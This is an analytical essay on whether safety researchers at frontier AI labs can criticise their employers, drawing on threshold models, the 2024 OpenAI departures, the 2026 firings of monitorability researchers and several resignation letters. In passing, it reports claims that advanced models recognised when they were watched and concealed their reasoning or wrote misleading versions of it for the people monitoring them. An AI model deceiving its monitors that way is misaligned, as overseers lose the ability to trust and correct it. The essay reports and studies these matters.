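METR has tried to stay financially independent of AI companies. It relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. The rule against employee donations seems fairly new. An earlier fundraising note by METR's founder, Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, suggests that METR once took some money from lab staff below the senior ranks, though this was less than half its funding.

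METR still depends on the labs for access to models, much of it free, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A lab that took offence couldn't cut METR's budget, but it could make METR's work more expensive and less informative by withdrawing access.

The labs also set conditions on what METR can see and publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. Its access is now much better. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, although the companies kept some control over non-public evidence.

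Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes newer arrangements. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. OpenAI ran a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

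A researcher who leaves a lab for METR may exchange one set of secrecy rules for another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, covering both its relationships with labs and access to their models. She would be freer to call the race reckless than to explain what she had seen.

Outside groups rely on personal contacts too. Nanda praised Redwood and METR for talking to lab staff throughout their research, which helps them understand what the companies could use. These conversations depend on lab employees feeling safe to talk. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties.

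Publicly pressuring a lab does not make someone unemployable in this field. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, publicly urged an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR contracted him to help with its inquiry and later hired him. OpenAI's investigators suspected him of leaking confidential information, which he denies. His case is encouraging, but he was already a prominent researcher at an outside organisation, and a junior employee leaving a lab might find it harder to get hired.

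Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, faces the same problem as METR whenever it needs access to an unreleased model. Universities can study models whose developers publish the weights, and a tenured professor can criticise every lab without risking her salary. But universities rarely have enough computing power for frontier research, and a professor may hesitate to offend the companies that hire her students.

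Government institutes have public money and legal authority, but they may have to deal with other governments as well as companies. 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026) repeated a claim from the Russian newspaper Vzglyad that the United States had barred OpenAI and Anthropic from sharing new models with Britain. This is weak evidence for such a major claim, but if the claim is true, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose access to those models even if neither it nor the labs wanted that.

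### Who can afford to criticise openly

The outspoken researchers described in Curi's Axios report of 2 October 2026 kept both their jobs and their power, which is strong evidence that speaking out does not always destroy influence. Employees told Curi that they had helped change OpenAI's position on regulation. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep their best people.

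Some of this influence may be exaggerated. Employees have reason to claim credit for a change they wanted. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which suits an official looking for someone to blame for a difficult negotiation. Curi's sources also said that executives were adapting to political backlash and safety incidents, so the companies might have changed course anyway. The clearest case of influence is the $25 million political donation that Greg Brockman dropped, but the timing alone does not prove the cause.

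After heavy criticism online, Anthropic also said it would rewrite the part of its draft federal bill that overrode state laws. Wiblin thinks the promised changes still leave states unable to halt dangerous training, and he urged people inside Anthropic to keep pressing the company.

The leverage Curi describes comes from scarcity, which a junior safety researcher mostly lacks. Suppose a star and a junior colleague both value honesty at 4, but the star would lose 4 by criticizing alone and the junior would lose 10. The star speaks even if nobody else does, while the junior waits until 60% of the team has spoken. Outspoken stars can help by raising that share, but two of them in a team of ten raise it only to 20%. The junior researcher may also reasonably think that the stars' safety is little evidence of her own.

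The scarcest people tend to be those who make models more capable. Safety researchers are valuable to a lab for a different reason, which is that their presence helps it argue that it takes the danger seriously. That gives them some power as a group. A single resignation from a safety team is embarrassing, but the lab can usually hire someone else who wants the job.

Junior researchers usually have less influence to protect as well. Rob Wiblin told Nanda that Barnes has argued that many technical people join labs hoping to steer big decisions, then spend nearly all their time on research and lack the skills for internal politics. Nanda partly agreed. He said that at Google DeepMind a few senior people deal with the rest of the organisation, and most others help by giving them good evidence and working code. For those others, fear of losing a job is a better reason for silence than fear of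 losing influence over strategy.

Automation could reduce even star researchers' leverage. If AI systems can do more of a researcher's work, the company loses less by firing her, and *k* rises. Junior staff would probably feel this first, because well-defined experiments are easier to automate than the choice of which experiments to run. The few people who still direct the research might become harder to replace for a while, and safety staff could gain leverage if companies need more people to check what automated researchers are doing.

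Anyone saving influence for later has to allow for it shrinking. If a researcher's influence shrinks by 30% a year, about half of it is left after two years, so the later decision would have to matter twice as much to justify the wait. She might reasonably expect that it will, but the AI progress that makes later decisions matter more could also leave her with less say in them.

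## Why voiced criticism can collapse suddenly

The threshold model also works in reverse. Someone who criticises a company because enough colleagues do has a reason to stop when some of them leave or go quiet. By stopping, she gives the next person the same reason.

### From a hundred critics to none

Suppose 100 people at a lab are all openly criticising a training run. Each person keeps speaking as long as the number of others speaking is at least their threshold. As in Granovetter's crowd, there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. Everyone sees 99 others speaking, so nobody stops.

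Then the person with a threshold of 0 resigns. The remaining 99 people each see 98 others speaking, so the person with a threshold of 99 stops. Everyone still speaking now sees 97 others, so the person with a threshold of 98 stops too. One person drops out in each round until the last critic, whose threshold is 1, sees nobody else speaking and stops.

Other resignations silence fewer people. If the person with a threshold of 50 leaves, the people with thresholds from 99 down to 51 stop one after another, but the other 50 go on speaking because each of them still sees 49 others speaking. If the person with a threshold of 99 leaves, nobody else stops. In general, when a person with threshold *t* leaves, *t* people go on speaking, though a newspaper would report a single resignation in every case.

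This collapse can be total, but it is slow. If people reconsidered once a week, the collapse would take almost two years, and outsiders might mistake it for a steady loss of interest. A sudden collapse requires many people with similar thresholds, which is plausible among colleagues who have the same concerns and stock packages.

### Why undoing the cause may not be enough

Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 people always speak, 10 never do, and the other 80 share a threshold of 30. All 80 are speaking, so there are 90 critics and each of the 80 sees 89 others. The company then gradually makes criticism riskier, which raises the shared threshold. Nobody stops while it is 89 or lower, but when it reaches 90, all 80 stop at once, leaving only the 10 who always speak.

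If the company restores the old conditions, the common threshold returns to 30, but each of the 80 now sees only 10 critics and stays silent. They start speaking again only when the threshold falls to 10 or below. When a collapse persists like this after its cause is removed, it is called hysteresis.

| Common threshold | Critics as the threshold rises from 30 | Critics as it falls again after the collapse |
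|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 10 |
| 60 | 90 | 10 |
| 89 | 90 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | (not reached) | 90 |

The threshold formula shows how large the gap can be. If each of the 80 values honesty (*e*) at 7, a penalty (*k*) of 10 gives a threshold of about 30. The penalty has to rise to about 70 before they stop speaking, then fall below 8 before they start again. So a company that cuts the penalty back to its original 10 will still have a quiet workforce, and may conclude that its staff have no complaints.

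The number of critics doesn't indicate how close a collapse is either. Among 90 critics with a common threshold of 30, 60 would have to leave before the rest went quiet, but with a threshold of 85, five departures would be enough.

People can also end the silence by speaking up together. At a threshold of 30, if 21 of the silent 80 spoke at the same moment, each would see 30 other critics, and the remaining 59 would join them.

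### When criticism fades gradually

Whether silence spreads depends on how many people are close to stopping. Suppose 50 people always speak and another 50 speak only if they see enough other critics, with thresholds at the odd numbers from 1 to 99. All 100 are speaking. When one of the people who always speak resigns, the person with a threshold of 99 stops. The person with the next threshold, 97, still sees 97 other critics and keeps speaking. Each further such resignation silences one more colleague, so after ten resignations, 80 people are still speaking.

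Criticism would also fade gradually if each person paid little attention to colleagues. Someone might stop criticizing because she had a new mortgage, or because the company had adopted her proposal, without affecting whether anyone else spoke up.

Silence is also harder to notice than speech. When a researcher stops publishing warnings, her colleagues could take months to realise it, since she may just be on holiday. That delay slows any chain of people responding to each other's silence. A public resignation or firing avoids the delay because everyone learns of it on the same day.

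### The critics most likely to leave

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) argues that the people who care most about quality, and who would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave when it declines. One of its examples is the Nigerian railway, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. The railway's most demanding customers switched to road transport instead of fighting for better trains, so management faced less pressure to improve.

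At a lab, such people would tend to have low thresholds, and in the example of 100 critics, their departure does the most damage. But exit can also support voice. Hirschman thought management listens more carefully to people who might leave, and that loyalty can persuade them to stay and argue. In a 1993 essay on East Germany, he described how mass emigration and street protest strengthened each other in 1989. A researcher who leaves and publishes her reasons may therefore make it easier for her former colleagues to speak.

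In 1974, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a related process that she called the spiral of silence. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining support. Those who think their opinion is losing support say less, which makes it seem less common than it is and discourages others who hold it. She also described a hard core who keep speaking regardless, like the 10 permanent critics in the example.

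Later evidence for the spiral is mixed. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan pooled 17 studies in 1997 and found only a very small link between believing that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it. In 2018 Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. The link was stronger when people discussed issues that directly affected them with family, friends or neighbours, which is closer to how a small team talks.

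A weak average effect does not rule out sudden collapses. If support for a view drops from 60% to 50%, people who need 30% or 90% support before they voice it won't change their behaviour, and a study of such people would find no effect. But almost any weak result could be explained away like this. These studies mostly concern politics, where people who speak up may lose a friend but rarely a job, so they provide little evidence about labs in either direction.

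### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by mid-May 2024. William Saunders of the Superalignment team resigned in February, and the alignment researcher Ryan Lowe left in March. In April, OpenAI reportedly fired two Superalignment researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe also left that month, and Sutskever and Leike left in May. By August, Goldman could name eight more, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

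Hirschman's argument fits the first group well. In November 2023, 95% of staff signed the letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return. Transformer reports that Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Leike and O'Keefe appear not to have signed, though Leike did call on the board to resign. So half of the eight departures apparently came from the 5% of staff who held out. If leaving were unrelated to signing, we'd expect fewer than one non-signer among the eight. The comparison exaggerates the pattern because Transformer counted only people known for their safety concerns, who were probably less likely to sign. Still, most signers stayed. About a year later, Sherwood News had a data company check the 702 names on the letter and found surprisingly low turnover.

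*Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* (Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues) reports that employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough before the board removed Altman. Sutskever then took questions from staff at a hastily arranged company meeting.

Kokotajlo gives the main account of what happened to criticism inside OpenAI after the departures. He told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company considered appropriate to publish. He also warned of groupthink, since what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends partly on what most people there believe. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company agreed "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.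 Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he was describing some of this from outside, though he still had friends at OpenAI.

A company can also become quieter because its critics leave, even if nobody is afraid to speak. Suppose 20 of 30 safety staff openly criticise the company, and 14 of those critics leave. Only 6 of the remaining 16 are critics, so the share falls from 67% to 38% without anyone who stayed changing their behaviour. Showing that silence spread would require checking whether the critics who stayed kept speaking, and nobody seems to have published that comparison for OpenAI.

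OpenAI also kept reorganising the people who stayed. Its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for artificial general intelligence, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Meyer (2024) reported his departure in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left later that year as the company put its safety and research teams under one leader. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which had assessed the risks of its models, soon after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July.

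Moving people between teams can weaken dissent even if nobody leaves the company. If all seven members of a team share a concern, each has six allies. If each then joins a different product team, she may have none on her new team. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the purpose of combining safety and research was to let safety work shape decisions about models earlier and more directly. A researcher might well have more influence over a product if she is on the team building it, even if she also finds it harder to oppose the launch.

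Criticism continued after the 2024 departures, with the "Right to Warn" letter appearing within weeks. Platformer counted 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind among its signatories. Only seven of the 13 gave their names, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

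OpenAI had opened another anonymous route in April 2024, a hotline that lets employees raise concerns without going through their manager. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Someone who would never confront her boss may use the hotline, but her colleagues do not see her report, so it cannot bring any of them past their thresholds. Fifty employees could report concerns about the same training run, each believing she was the only one.

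Kokotajlo called the departures "slow and steady", which fits a gradual decline better than a sudden collapse. OpenAI lost many of the people most willing to object, but it is much less clear that their leaving made the rest stop objecting.

### The October 2026 firings

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on keeping AI models monitorable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this reasoning to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Mint reports that in 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author.

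They had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that might do more of their reasoning out of sight. In the summer of 2026, Balesni used an internal Slack channel to post a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. The channel had two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and others had written a similar proposal of their own, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and argued internally that METR might not get enough access. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang had coined the term "pacing", which lab employees used in their July letter calling for a slowdown.

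OpenAI first said that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three safety researchers it fired handled research information, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put none of the reasons in writing.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
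|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which message had been wrong |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

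A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their concern that the company's communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They wrote that staff had previously been able to disagree openly and consult independent safety organisations, but no longer knew where they stood. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models and let its researchers talk to the wider field. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

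Individually, they went further. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for raising concerns about monitoring. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Balesni thought the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three, and urged employees to take a stand.

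OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and said it had supported the three researchers' work and valued their willingness to challenge ideas. It also agreed with them about monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The company told the public broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated its policies more than once.

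Later reporting traced the dispute to a leak. On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team questioned several employees, including the three. Investigators asked them to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. A spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report Mint carried, that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this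 was not the only reason for the firings.

Wiblin considered the reasons weak and probably pretextual, because OpenAI fired all three people at the same hour but gave a different reason for each. His suspicion is reasonable, but a single leak inquiry could also turn up a different breach by each person it examined, and the inquiry gives OpenAI a plausible motive unrelated to their criticism. The article was about model designs, which OpenAI guards closely, and a company that found staff sending disappearing messages to a suspected leaker would have trouble ruling those staff out as sources. OpenAI has not published evidence that any of the three was the source.

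The two explanations also overlap. The researchers who cared most about hidden reasoning were likely to know a lot about the new designs and to discuss the subject with outside experts, so anyone investigating a leak about those designs would naturally start with them. A leak inquiry can therefore fall mainly on a company's critics even if nobody intends to punish criticism.

OpenAI has fired staff for disputed reasons before. When it fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The Decoder reported at the time that nobody outside the company knew what he and Izmailov had allegedly leaked. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed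 a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). Each case may have an innocent explanation, but staff who remember all of them may find the latest explanation harder to believe.

Colleagues act on what they believe happened, so the firings could silence people whatever OpenAI's motive was. A firing both removes a critic and makes those who remain think that criticism is more dangerous. In the example with 90 critics, suppose the 80 who are not permanent critics each keep speaking only if they see at least 80 other critics. If three of the permanent critics left, each of the 80 would still see 86 others and keep speaking. If the threshold rose to 87 and nobody left, each would see 89 others and keep speaking. But if both happened on the same day, each would need to see 87 others but see only 86, so all 80 would stop speaking.

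OpenAI probably made this worse by choosing not to explain the breach. Employees who know only that a colleague broke trust while working with METR are safest avoiding METR altogether, but if they knew the specific offense, such as sending a confidential design to an outsider, they could avoid just that. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff can deal with outside auditors. OpenAI may have had good legal reasons to keep the details private, but it could have published such rules without discussing anyone's dismissal.

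### Did criticism at OpenAI stop?

A collapse should appear as less criticism from named people who still work at the company. Before the firings, many staff were willing to speak. The three fired researchers and OpenAI agree that employees often disagreed openly. OpenAI staff had signed the July letter, and in late September The New York Times reported that employees had taken concerns about security and testing to executives. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) mentions that OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam warned publicly in September that models were getting better at recognising when people were watching them, but his warning concerned the technology more than his employer's conduct.

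There is little evidence about the weeks afterwards. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He was in a good position to hear this, but he was also in a dispute with the company, and the colleagues who contacted him were probably the most worried. The main reports on the firings and the November unrest name no current OpenAI employee who criticised the company after 1 October. But they cover only a small part of what its staff write, and nobody appears to have counted such statements before and after.

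Even a clear drop in voiced criticism might not result from fear. By early October OpenAI had scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and Altman had endorsed a slower pace. He later praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. An employee who had spent the summer asking for these things had less to criticize in October, whether or not she was afraid.

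The best evidence that dissent continued is Mills's Axios report of 24 November, in which more than two dozen sources described OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to control unreleased models much more powerful than their public ones. They said the most advanced models sometimes concealed their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

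This is hard to reconcile with a complete collapse at OpenAI, since people there were evidently still arguing eight weeks after the firings. But Mills does not separate her sources by company, and some worked at neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. If 20 of the sources were at Anthropic, the report would contain little evidence about how willing OpenAI's staff were to speak. It also can't show whether any of the anonymous sources had previously criticised their company by name.

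The anonymity is weak evidence that the firings stopped staff from criticizing openly. OpenAI's current employees had already withheld their names from the 2024 letter. Anthropic's staff also spoke anonymously to Mills, although Anthropic had not fired these researchers, so they had their own reasons, which could include ordinary confidentiality rules or the value of their shares after the company's stock market debut. The report may also reflect growing alarm more than growing fear. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes a commentator, Andrew Curran, whose personal impression was that attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June, well before the firings.

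Anonymous criticism also encourages colleagues less than named criticism does, because they still don't know whose support they could count on. Representative Greg Casar said in response to the Axios report that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. That would require some of them to give their names.

Criticism at OpenAI most likely continued, at least privately and through reporters. Named criticism may have fallen, but the evidence cannot establish that or show why. A better test would track how often OpenAI employees who had criticised the company under their own names before October did so afterwards, and compare them with similar employees at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If all three groups criticised less often, the cause was probably something they shared, such as companies adopting their demands. A drop only at OpenAI would point to the firings.

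That test would miss the change Korbak described most specifically, that staff had become afraid to talk to outside safety groups. Those conversations were mostly private, so they could stop without a visible drop in public criticism. METR and Redwood are well placed to notice if their contacts at OpenAI stop answering. METR declined NPR's request for comment on the firings, according to KJZZ.

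## What departure letters reveal and when colleagues follow

Departure letters are easier to study than private conversations because they are dated, signed and public. A colleague who reads one learns what the writer thinks, and may also be able to work out what the writer gave up by saying so and whether the view was one to expect from that person.

The writer's sacrifice matters because people often complain without giving anything up. If a colleague knows that the writer gave up 10 units to send a letter, she can infer from the threshold formula that the writer valued honesty (*e*) at 10 or more. A letter that required no sacrifice could come from someone who places little value on honesty. Jacob Coxon's sacrifice was unusually visible because he left Anthropic after four months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that employees have to stay for six before their stock vests.

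How much a departure letter changes a colleague's mind depends on the writer's reputation. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 30% chance that her lab is being reckless. A well-known internal critic then resigns and publishes a harsh letter. She thinks this person would write such a letter 90% of the time if the lab were reckless and 80% of the time if it weren't, so the letter raises her estimate only to about 33%. Suppose the same letter had instead come from someone who had never complained. If she thought this person would write it 20% of the time if the lab were reckless and 2% of the time if it weren't, her estimate would rise from 30% to about 81%.

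The critic's silence is more informative than the uncomplaining colleague's. If the critic leaves without commenting, her estimate falls from 30% to 18%, but if the uncomplaining colleague does the same, it falls only to 26%. Neither inference is reliable if the person leaving might have signed a secret non-disparagement agreement.

### Moderates and radicals in Leipzig

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann used this kind of reasoning to explain the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig. In late September 1989, several thousand people marched against the East German government. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, and by early November hundreds of thousands were marching.

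In her model, nobody knows exactly how bad the government is, but each person has some experience of it. Radicals protest and loyal supporters stay at home regardless of their own experience. Moderates protest only if their experience convinces them that the government is bad. The public can't tell radicals from moderates in a crowd, but it has a rough idea of how many radicals there are. People subtract that number from the turnout and treat the remainder as evidence about the government. If the remainder is large, more moderates conclude that the government is bad and join the next march, but if turnout is disappointing, the movement shrinks.

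People who expect 5,000 radicals to march therefore learn nothing from a march of 5,000. A march of 8,000 is much more informative, because 3,000 of the marchers must be people who would have stayed home under a better government. It is also more informative than a march of 20,000 where 20,000 radicals were expected.

In Granovetter's model, by contrast, every participant counts equally, and people join because enough others have, whereas Lohmann's moderates join because they have learned something. The Leipzig protests don't clearly distinguish the two explanations, because the security forces held back on 9 October, which probably made the marches that followed both safer and more persuasive.

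At a lab, the radicals would be the people everyone already knows are worried, including many safety researchers. A moderate might be an engineer who has spent years making models more capable. Colleagues also know who wrote a letter, so they don't have to guess who is dissenting, as they would with a crowd.

Lohmann's model also fits labs less well because researchers on the same team have often seen the same test results, whereas Leipzig's residents had each seen different parts of the regime. A teammate's departure letter may therefore tell a researcher little about the lab that she didn't know. She would learn more from a letter by a senior person who had been in meetings she never attended.

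### Five letters

Jan Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI in a series of posts on X in May 2024. The other four letters date from 2026.

| Writer and role | Main claim | Financial stake | Time between leaving and speaking | Named support from current staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Amount unknown; OpenAI's exit terms then threatened vested equity | A few days | Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do |
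| Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team | Pressure makes it hard to act on one's values | Amount unknown; at least two years' service | None; he posted on his last day | None widely reported |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users | Unknown | Days at most; her essay announced the resignation | None widely reported |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic safety researcher | Competition makes labs underinvest in safety, and the public can't see the danger | Unknown | Two weeks | None widely reported, though his former manager had just backed Coxon's similar warning |
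| Shaya Zarkesh, leader of an Anthropic research infrastructure team | The belief in staying ahead has sped up the race and hampered cooperation | Amount unknown; nearly two years' service | About three months | None widely reported |

The last column is the least certain. Journalists quote newsworthy replies, so a junior colleague's public "I agree" could easily have been missed.

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised to supply it, which made the complaint specific and embarrassing. Later that month he joined Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024) suggested at the time that growing distrust of Altman might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Leike's posts therefore criticized OpenAI's conduct, and his next job was at another frontier lab.

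Hitzig also objected to something only her own lab was doing. She argued in *The New York Times* that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on those confidences could allow manipulation that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent. Global News quotes her describing a "slow realization" that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she joined to help answer. She presumably had doubts for some time before she resigned, though we can't tell from the phrase how many she had shared with colleagues.

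In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that he had planned to explain his decision "at some point", but that Coxon's resignation that week made him want to say more now. This is unusually direct evidence that one person speaking out can lead another to do so sooner. However, Benton had already left Anthropic and was about to join METR, so Coxon's example affected when he spoke, and perhaps how much he said, but not his decision to leave.

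Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He also described colleagues who felt trapped because they thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. A safety researcher who joins an independent evaluator is roughly the person one would expect to write this, so his own opinion would carry little weight in Lohmann's model. His description of his colleagues is more informative, though it is second-hand and he may have known the worried ones best.

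### Sharma's goodbye

Sharma's letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, opens with thanks. He praises his colleagues' brilliance and kindness and says he has achieved what he wanted to. He lists his work on why AI models flatter their users, on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and on one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

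Sharma's criticism comes in the next paragraph. He writes that he has seen how hard it is to act on one's values, in himself, in society, and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He doesn't say where the pressures came from or what anyone set aside, and almost any organisation could accept this description of itself. He also writes that the world is in peril from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI is only one.

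Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter's footnotes and closing poem, but noted its suggestion that Anthropic might be departing from its principles to compete.

In one of those footnotes, Sharma says he wrote about the pressures in more detail in two documents, one called "Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability", which he would like to share but can't because of confidentiality agreements. The letter was vague to the public, but colleagues who had read the documents may have known exactly what he meant. They would also have learned little from the letter, while colleagues who hadn't read the documents would not have known what they were being asked to support.

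Sharma may also have meant just what he wrote. He said he hoped to take a poetry degree, had not expected so many people to share the letter, and was entering a period of silence. Someone can leave a job because he has finished what he came to do and wants a different life. Reading the letter as coded dissent assumes that he was hiding a harsher view, so the letter can't be evidence that he was.

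### Zarkesh's case against staying ahead

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on reinforcement learning for models that operate computers, and rose to lead a team that built internal research infrastructure. He was not a safety researcher, and in Lohmann's terms he is much closer to a moderate than Sharma or Benton are.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people, but argues that this is how the trouble starts. If the staff believe that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise on safety becomes easier to justify if it helps them do so. The writer was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make the company fall behind.

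He traces the effect through Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also cites Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

Zarkesh thinks the same belief distorts how Anthropic sees other companies. Anthropic's case for racing depends partly on its competitors being untrustworthy, so a more charitable view of OpenAI would make its acceleration harder to defend. Employees face the same problem, because thinking better of a competitor means thinking less of their own work. He credits Anthropic with valuable research and costly recent decisions, but finds its net impact "hard to justify". He believes it has sped up the race and that its hawkish views of competitors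 and China have hampered cooperation.

This explains well why Anthropic's staff might distrust OpenAI even if OpenAI deserved better, but it doesn't show that their distrust is mistaken. A belief can be convenient and also true, and eight weeks before the date on the letter, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for reasons it would not fully explain. Zarkesh's main example of good faith is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are normally closely guarded. He calls this an olive branch, but acknowledges that a slowdown based on that measure might suit OpenAI's competitive position.

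His letter also complicates the idea that employees hide settled views until they leave. He had reservations when he resigned, but he says his conviction grew over the next three months, in hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He did not fully recognise his motivated reasoning until he had left. Even if he had answered honestly, an anonymous survey in his last month at Anthropic would probably have recorded milder criticism than his letter does. Preference falsification explains this less well than the possibility that his beliefs had shifted to suit his job. But his beliefs may equally have shifted after he left to suit the people he was talking to, since those who talk to a former Anthropic employee about AI safety are not a random sample either.

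IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, which relays a Business Insider report, says that Zarkesh called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman and urges his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company.

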